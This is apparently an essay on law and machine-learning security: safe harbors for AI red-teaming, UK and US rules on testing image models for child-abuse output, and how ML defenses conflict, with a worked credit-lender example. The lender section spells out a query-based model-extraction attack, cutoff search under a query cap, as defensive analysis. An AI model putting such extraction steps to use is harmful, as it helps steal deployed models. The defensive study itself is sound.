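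Providers have good reasons for these terms. They can't tell a researcher's jailbreak attempt from a criminal's when it arrives, and if they had to tolerate anyone who claimed to be a researcher, they could no longer ban attackers. Careless tests can also expose other customers' data, and publishing a jailbreak too early helps people who want to use it.

A safe harbor protects researchers who follow stated rules, such as avoiding other people's data and reporting flaws privately first. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue these researchers or ban them. The promise not to ban them is harder to keep, because an automated system may close an account before anyone reads the researcher's explanation. Registering researchers in advance would help, though it would give the company some control over who may criticize it.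 Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

Legislators can protect researchers without relying on each company's goodwill. In December 2025, Portugal amended its cybercrime law to exempt security research that serves the public interest. To qualify, researchers must limit their tests to what is necessary, promptly report what they find and avoid causing harm. The exemption covers computer systems in general, so it is unclear how far it protects someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous answers rather than conventional security flaws.

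### When the test material is itself illegal

An ordinary safe harbor is not enough when possessing the output of a test is a crime. The main example is child sexual abuse material. British law bans such images even if AI generated them, and US law generally does too. A developer that tests whether its image generator can produce them therefore risks committing an offense.

The reasons for the ban apply to generated images as well as photographs. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that offenders often use the likeness of real children, including existing victims, and use the images for grooming and blackmail. Large numbers of generated images can also make it harder for the police to find children who need help. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated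 videos of this kind in 2025. Too wide an exception to the ban could give offenders a defense in court.

The ban also prevents developers from checking their safeguards. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government conceded that companies either could not legally test whether a model could produce such material or faced significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or verify that a fix worked. This is a problem for companies subject to the EU's new ban on systems that can easily produce the material, because their safeguards must demonstrably prevent it or make it less likely.

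In the United Kingdom, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let ministers create a legal defense for people they authorize to test technology. The sections came into force on June 29, 2026, and the offenses they cover also include extreme pornography and some offenses involving intimate images of adults. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorization, withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaching the conditions a criminal offense punishable by a fine. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

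A developer can't rely on the testing defense until ministers use the power to make regulations and both Houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers don't appear to have made any by early December.

The same Act creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The published text of the Act lists this offense as not yet in force. The government says the offense targets people who optimize models for abuse and won't criminalize ordinary AI developers. Investigators who examine such tools will still need a defense, so the future testing regulations can cover this offense too.

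The government left the details to regulations because both the technology and the list of suitable testers may change. Ministers can also authorize a new tester more quickly than Parliament can amend a statute. But a developer waiting for authorization can't test a new safeguard, even if attackers have already defeated the old one.

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that no US federal law protected companies or researchers who test models for this material. Arkansas and some other states have exceptions for such testing, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Federal law gives a defense to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This defense fits accidental discovery much better than planned testing.

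Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated images of this material but not others. A developer can't know in advance which kind a model will produce, so it can't rely on this protection to make testing legally safe.

Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, favors a narrow federal statute. Mithani's article also describes several weaker options:

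| Option | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A Justice Department letter promising not to prosecute testers | The department can withdraw it |
| An executive order | The next president can revoke it |
| Private agreements with individual companies | They don't work for large numbers of companies |

The main objection to any exception is that an offender could pose as a safety tester. To address this, Pfefferkorn proposes limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would make testers easier to identify and let a company respond quickly to a new attack, but it would exclude independent researchers. The British approach can include outside charities and lets ministers vet each tester, but testing takes longer to begin.

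Developers now must rely on the few organizations that may lawfully handle the material. An engineer at Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools to detect child abuse, told Mithani that when its models don't perform as expected, his team must wait for feedback from these partners, which slows the work. Removing abuse images from training data avoids some of the legal problem, but Mithani cites preliminary research suggesting that this may not be enough.

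In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of people without their consent, Pfefferkorn again urged Congress to protect responsible testing. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, supported the proposal but expressed doubt that xAI was much interested in making its model safer. A safe harbor would help companies that want to test but are afraid to, while those unwilling to test would change their behavior only if a law also required them to show that their safeguards work.

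## Combining defenses when several duties apply at once

A company has to test each combination of defenses as a whole, because testing them separately doesn't show whether they work together. One defense can undo another or increase the risk that another is supposed to reduce. Two defenses can also together reduce accuracy by more than the company can accept. Hanson and colleagues stress that a model has to meet all its legal obligations at once, and that nobody can tell before training how a measure for one obligation will affect the others.

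### How a defense changes unrelated risks

In *SoK*, Duddu and colleagues collected published findings on how seven defenses affect eight risks. They suggest that most side effects come from overfitting and memorization. A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. Memorization concerns a single record, z_i, with input x_i and correct label y_i:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{after training with } z_i]-\Pr[f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{after training without } z_i]$$

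Suppose a credit model correctly predicts an unusual borrower's default 95 percent of the time if her record was in the training data, and 30 percent of the time otherwise. Her memorization score is the difference, 0.65. A model can memorize a few such borrowers without overfitting, because they hardly change its average accuracy.

A defense that changes what a model memorizes affects every attack that exploits memorization. For example, if a developer filters outliers out of the training data and retrains the model, it memorizes other records instead, and these become easier targets for membership inference.

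The survey names eight factors that influence overfitting and memorization:

- **Data:** the size of the training set, the number of rare cases in it, the number of input attributes, and how far the model relies on attributes that keep their meaning when conditions change
- **Training:** how smoothly the error varies, how far the training records lie from the decision boundary, and how much the model's outputs differ between training records and new ones, between groups of people, or between models
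- **Model:** its capacity, which grows with the number of parameters

The table shows the main side effects in the survey. Attribute inference means working out a hidden trait of one person, and distribution inference means learning something about the training set as a whole, such as the share of women in it.

| Defense | Unrelated risks that rise | Unrelated risks that fall |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Extraction, membership inference, data reconstruction, distribution inference, unequal accuracy | False claims of model ownership |
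| Outlier removal | Membership inference, attribute inference, unequal accuracy | Evasion |
| Differential privacy | Evasion, unequal accuracy | Attribute inference |
| Fairness constraints | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference | Attribute inference, distribution inference |
| Explanations | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, membership inference, data reconstruction, attribute inference | None clearly |

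Some of these findings are disputed. For example, one study in the survey found that differential privacy can improve resistance to evasion with the right settings.

An engineer trying to predict an untested interaction between a defense and a risk looks for factors they share. Adversarial training and membership inference share six. Four of them, including the distance from the decision boundary, suggest that adversarial training should lower the risk of membership inference. The other two, capacity and the difference in outputs between training records and new ones, suggest the opposite. Experiments have found a higher risk, so going with the majority of factors would give the wrong prediction.

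Duddu and colleagues get the right answer by giving more weight to differences in outputs, which most inference attacks exploit. They also used the method to predict that fairness constraints would make data reconstruction harder, and tested that prediction. But the method depends on expert judgment, so it is better for deciding what to test than for proving that a model is safe. *Amulet* (2025), which introduces a software library for such tests, notes that nobody has evaluated all the factors comprehensively.

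### The DEF\CON procedure

*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, by Duddu and colleagues, describes a quick procedure called DEF\CON that engineers can use to spot likely conflicts between two defenses before paying to train the model. The procedure has four questions, but any one pair of defenses needs at most three of them.

1. **Do both defenses act at the same stage (before, during or after training)?** If so, go to question 2. Otherwise, go to question 3.
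2. **Does the second defense change the whole model or every training record?** If so, it will probably override the first, so the two conflict. If it changes only some records or answers, or nothing at all, they are compatible.
3. **Does the earlier defense rely on a weakness in the model?** If not, the two are compatible. A watermark does rely on one, because the owner plants it in the same way that an attacker plants a backdoor.
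4. **Does the later defense reduce that weakness, even as a side effect?** If so, the two conflict. If not, they are compatible.

Adversarial training and differential privacy both change the whole model during training, so the procedure predicts a conflict at question 2. Adversarial training and explanations act at different stages, and adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness, so the procedure predicts no conflict between them at question 3.

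Duddu and colleagues compared DEF\CON with a naive rule that treats defenses as compatible only if they act at different stages. They scored both by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentages of compatible and conflicting pairs classified correctly. Earlier experiments had covered five compatible pairs and three conflicting pairs. DEF\CON correctly classified four of the compatible pairs and all three conflicting pairs, for a score of (80 + 100)/2 = 90 percent. The naive rule also classified four of the compatible pairs correctly but none of the conflicting pairs, for a score of 40 percent.

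The team then tested 30 new pairs. DEF\CON recognized all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicting ones, for a score of 81 percent. Adjusting the defenses' settings resolved one of the three conflicts it had missed, which raised the score to 86 percent. The naive rule scored 36 percent, but it is a weak baseline, since calling every pair compatible would score 50 percent. A more useful result for a company is that 23 of the 25 pairs DEF\CON cleared worked together after tuning.

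One of the two remaining errors would be serious in practice. DEF\CON classified adversarial training followed by pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters to weaken backdoors, as compatible. But pruning reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy under attack from 37 percent to zero on photographs of faces, and from 77 to 46 percent on pictures of clothing. The procedure misses this kind of conflict because it checks whether one defense overrides another only when both act at the same stage.

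DEF\CON has other limits that matter to a lender:

- The tests used image classifiers. Only four of the 11 defenses worked on a census dataset, which has rows and columns like a lender's data. They gave just two valid pairs, and DEF\CON classified both correctly.
- The team left out ten pairs in which both defenses act during training. One of these is adversarial training with differential privacy, so the predicted conflict is untested here, and other researchers have combined the two by redesigning the training method.
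- The answer is only "conflict" or "no conflict". It doesn't include the size of the loss or the effect on the model's ordinary accuracy.

DEF\CON checks combinations of more than two defenses pair by pair, and its team gave five examples of three defenses that it could combine. But pairwise checks can miss a breach of a legal limit. If three defenses each add 2 percentage points of error and the law allows 5, every pair passes but all three together fail. *Landseer* (2026) notes that recent research on combinations has covered at most two defenses at a time. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since 11 defenses form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three.

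DEF\CON's results may not carry over to language models, so a chatbot company should start from studies of those models. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) tested 32 defended language models, including 14 released by the defenses' inventors, and found cases in which a defense increased a risk it wasn't meant to address. For four of these cases, the researchers trained a comparison model on school mathematics problems for the same number of steps, which helps show whether the defense caused the change or any extra training would have. *Defenses at Odds* (2026) examines the effects of applying safety, fairness and privacy defenses to a language model one after another.

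### Watermarks against privacy and robustness

A company may want a watermark to prove theft, differential privacy to support a claim that its model is anonymous, and adversarial training to meet a security duty. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained more than 1,000 image models to test whether these defenses work together. Each watermark consisted of 100 out-of-place images with chosen labels. The owner runs a suspect model on these images and counts how many of the chosen labels it returns.

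Differential privacy destroyed most of the watermark. Without differential privacy, models returned 97 to 99 percent of the labels chosen for the watermark. With an epsilon of 3, they returned 36 percent on handwritten digits, 30 percent on clothing and 12 percent on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. This happened because the watermark works only if the model memorizes a few odd records, and differential privacy limits the influence of every record.

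Whether that makes the watermark useless depends on the proof the owner needs. Szyller and Asokan count a drop of more than 30 percentage points as a conflict. They also give a formula for the chance that an unrelated model would match the labels by luck. With ten possible labels, an unrelated model should match about 10 of the 100:

$$\Pr[X\ge k]=\sum_{j=k}^{100}\binom{100}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,100-j}$$

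The chance of at least 12 matches is about 30 percent, so the watermark on the photographs proves nothing. The chance of at least 30 matches is about 2 in 100 million, so the weakened watermark on the clothing model could still identify an exact copy. A thief who copied the model through queries might reproduce less of the watermark.

When the watermark was combined with adversarial training, it survived almost perfectly, but the model became easier to attack. Accuracy under attack fell from 69 to 51 percent on clothing and from 82 to 65 percent on the photographs. A company that checked only the watermark would miss this drop. DEF\CON correctly predicts that the two defenses conflict, but it wrongly assumes that adversarial training will suppress the watermark.

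The researchers tried weaker settings and found no good compromise. They then trained the watermark separately from the rest of the data, without the noise of differential privacy. The watermark recovered to 97 percent on digits, 99 percent on clothing and 67 percent on photographs, but this left part of the training outside the privacy guarantee. The owner can argue that pictures of traffic signs contain nobody's personal data. A company that relies on differential privacy to call its model anonymous should document that argument carefully. The same change did little for adversarial training.

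Other ways to prove ownership have different weaknesses. The radioactive data method makes tiny changes to some training images so that the owner can later detect models trained on them. Dataset inference tests whether a suspect model responds to the owner's training records as if it had been trained on them, without adding anything to the owner's model.

| Ownership check | With differential privacy | With adversarial training |
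|---|---|---|
| Watermark of odd images | Mostly lost | Survives, but the model resists attacks less well |
| Radioactive data | Weaker but still detectable | Lost |
| Dataset inference | Works | Works |

Szyller and Asokan found that dataset inference, which looks like the obvious choice, can lead to a false accusation against a developer whose model learned from similar data. This could easily happen between two lenders that use the same kind of loan records.

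Suppliers can also cause these conflicts. A company might buy images from a seller that marks them with radioactive data, then rent a training service that adds its own watermark. Adversarial training would erase the seller's mark, and the service's watermark would make the model less robust. The company should ask both suppliers about hidden marks before it signs, and a contract that requires a mark should name the training methods that are incompatible with it.

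### Hard limits, weights and penalties

Once a company has measured its combinations, it can treat each duty as a hard limit, as the feasible set does, and choose among the combinations that remain. Alternatively, it can give each goal a weight and minimize the total:

$$\min_{S}\ \alpha_1\,\mathrm{error}(S)+\alpha_2\,\mathrm{unfairness}(S)+\alpha_3\,\mathrm{leakage}(S)$$

Assigning weights to accuracy and privacy lets a company trade a little accuracy for a large gain in privacy. It can also lead the company to choose an unlawful model or miss the best lawful one. Three hypothetical designs illustrate this under a legal limit of 10 percent on errors.

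| Design | Error | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 6% | 60% |
| Light adversarial training | 9% | 40% |
| Heavy adversarial training | 10.5% | 10% |

Let w be the weight on successful attacks, with a weight of 1 on errors. Light training beats no training only if w is above 0.15, and it beats heavy training only if w is below 0.05. No weight meets both conditions, so light training never has the lowest weighted total. But heavy training breaks the legal limit, which makes light training the most secure lawful design. The company should therefore apply the hard limits first and use weights only to choose among the remaining designs.

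A third approach treats the regulator and the company as players in a game. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, simulate a builder that wants accuracy, a privacy regulator that sets a maximum ε, and a fairness regulator that sets a maximum gap γ between groups. The builder minimizes

$$\mathrm{error}+\lambda_{p}C_{p}\max(0,\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon)+\lambda_{f}C_{f}\max(0,\hat\gamma-\gamma)$$

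Here ε̂ and γ̂ are the values the regulators measure on the finished model. C sets the size of each penalty, and λ converts the penalty into the builder's own terms. Suppose raising epsilon from a permitted 2 to 6 would lower the error rate by 3 percentage points, or 0.03. The researchers estimated a λ of 0.01 for privacy on two sets of face photographs. With that value, the penalty in the builder's terms is 0.01 × C × 4 = 0.04C, so the builder gains from the breach whenever C is below 0.75.

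In the simulations, builders that faced no penalties ended up breaking the privacy or fairness limit. Moderate penalties didn't always prevent this. In one test, the regulators raised both penalties from 1 to 3, which ended the fairness breaches but increased the privacy breaches. Raising the privacy penalty to 4.5 then ended those too. Regulators that set penalties separately could therefore push a company from one breach into another.

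When builders chose first, their models were about 5 percentage points more accurate, but epsilon was 4 higher on average. An increase of that size can remove most of the privacy guarantee. For example, raising epsilon from 2 to 6 raises the maximum share of training records that an attacker can identify, at a 1 percent false positive rate, from 7.4 to 99.8 percent. Late technical standards are therefore a concern, because companies are choosing their designs before the standards exist.

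Yaghini and colleagues acknowledge that results for one task may not apply to another, and their main tests used photographs of faces. They also assume that the privacy regulator can estimate a model's epsilon, which is very hard without access to the training procedure.

Hard limits suit duties with a clear line, such as a ban, a required notice or a 30-day deletion term. For an open standard such as "appropriate" accuracy, lawyers can estimate a minimum, and weights can guide the choice among defenses that meet it. Weights expressed in money also suit a promise whose only agreed remedy is a refund, such as an uptime guarantee.

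The game is most useful to those who write the rules, including large customers that draft contracts. A company shouldn't use it to decide whether breaking a statute is worth the fine, because authorities can often do more than fine the company, such as order it to withdraw the system.

### A lender in the EU and the US

The invented lender now offers its credit model through an interface to loan brokers in the EU and the US, who send applications and receive answers within seconds. The model is a logistic regression with 20 features, and its error rate is 6 percent without defenses. In this example, the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply, as they will from December 2027. All figures are illustrative.

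| Candidate defense | Main threat | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Altered applications | 3 points |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference | 3 points |
| Noise in every score | Copying | 0.5 points |
| Coarse answers (decision and reasons, but no score) | Copying and membership inference | None |
| Query cap of 25 a day per broker | Copying | None |
| Full query logs for 90 days | Attacks spread over time | None |

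Six defenses form 2⁶ = 64 combinations, including the one with no defense. The lender applies its duties one at a time.

| Duty | What it rules out | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Give true reasons | Noise in every score | 32 |
| Keep errors at or below 10% | Adversarial training together with differential privacy | 24 |
| Avoid unjustified harm to protected groups | Differential privacy | 16 |
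| Broker contract: return the exact score | Coarse answers, noise in every score | 8 |
| Broker contract: delete query data after 30 days | 90-day logs | 4 |
| Article 15: address altered applications and confidentiality attacks | Any combination that ignores either threat | 1 |

The third duty requires judgment. In the lender's tests, differential privacy lowers the ratio of approval rates between two groups to 0.75. No law discussed here makes that ratio automatically unlawful, but the lender's lawyers doubt they could justify it in the EU, or in US states that still recognize disparate impact, when the lender could protect borrowers in less harmful ways.

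The only option left is adversarial training with a query cap. This combination gives weak protection against membership inference, because the simplest attack needs just one query per person. The lender would have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and test that claim on the finished model.

The numbers in the last column depend on the order of the duties, though the final result doesn't. If the lender had started with the contract's exact-score term, that term would have removed 48 combinations instead of eight. To see which duties really restrict it, the lender can leave out one duty at a time and keep the other five.

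| Duty removed | Combinations left | Defense regained |
|---|---|---|
| True reasons | 1 | None, because the contract also rules out noise |
| Error limit | 1 | None, because differential privacy still harms one group |
| Non-discrimination | 1 | None, because the error limit still rules out differential privacy with adversarial training |
| Exact score | 3 | Coarse answers |
| 30-day deletion | 2 | 90-day logs |
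| Article 15 security | 4 | None, and the three new options protect less |

Two duties block differential privacy, so relaxing only one would not let the lender use it. The lender would need a private model that is more accurate and treats the groups more equally. Each contract term, however, is the only obstacle to a useful defense, so relaxing that term would make the defense available.

Suppose the brokers agree to drop the exact-score term. Before the change, an attacker with one broker account could copy the model with 21 queries, one more than the number of features. The cap allows 25 a day, so the attack would succeed on the first day.

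With coarse answers, the attacker has to search for the point where the decision changes. They start with an approved application and change one feature until the model rejects it. Halving the interval between the two values ten times locates the cutoff to about 1/1,000 of that interval, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Repeating this for 20 features takes 200 queries, plus one to confirm the starting point. At 25 queries a day, the attack now lasts until the ninth day.

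That is nearly ten times as many queries, but an attacker with nine broker accounts could still finish in one day. Coarse answers also make it harder to tune a dishonest application, because a broker can no longer see whether each small change raised the score. But honest brokers lose a number they may use to compare lenders, so they might ask for a lower fee. US applicants whom the lender refuses may still be entitled to their score, but an attacker would need a real application to get each one.

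The lender can also improve its position without renegotiating the contract by adding 30-day logs, which the contract allows, to its list as a seventh candidate. A search for the cutoff produces a series of almost identical applications, and a 30-day log would easily hold nine days of them. A company should check that its list of defenses is complete before it pays to change a contract.

### Is law really the limit?

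A skeptic could argue that companies are held back by cost and accuracy rather than law, since law rarely forbids a defense outright. A good deal of evidence supports this. Article 15 of the AI Act bans no defense by name, and watermarks and differential privacy would conflict without any law. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Szyller and Asokan found that differential privacy reduced accuracy from 92 to 38 percent with the type of model they used, which is reason enough for a company to reject it without considering the law.

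Many companies may have too few security tools for the law to narrow their choice of defenses. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, though those interviews are now old.

The objection is weaker when a duty sets a hard limit on a technical drawback, such as the lender's limit on error. Contracts also matter more than the objection implies, because they can rule out a defense that has almost no technical drawbacks. Coarse answers add no error and are easy to provide, but the lender couldn't use them until the brokers agreed.

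Removing legal duties would not necessarily lead to stronger defenses either. In simulations by Yaghini and colleagues, model builders gave up privacy or fairness for accuracy when nobody penalized them. Without the security duty, the lender could lawfully use three more combinations, but all three are less secure than the one already allowed.

A company can check whether the objection applies to its own model. Its engineers choose the combination of defenses they would use if only cost, accuracy and security mattered, and its lawyers then mark each defense that a duty rules out. If they mark nothing, the company should spend its money on better engineering. If the only obstacle is a contract term, it should call the customer first.
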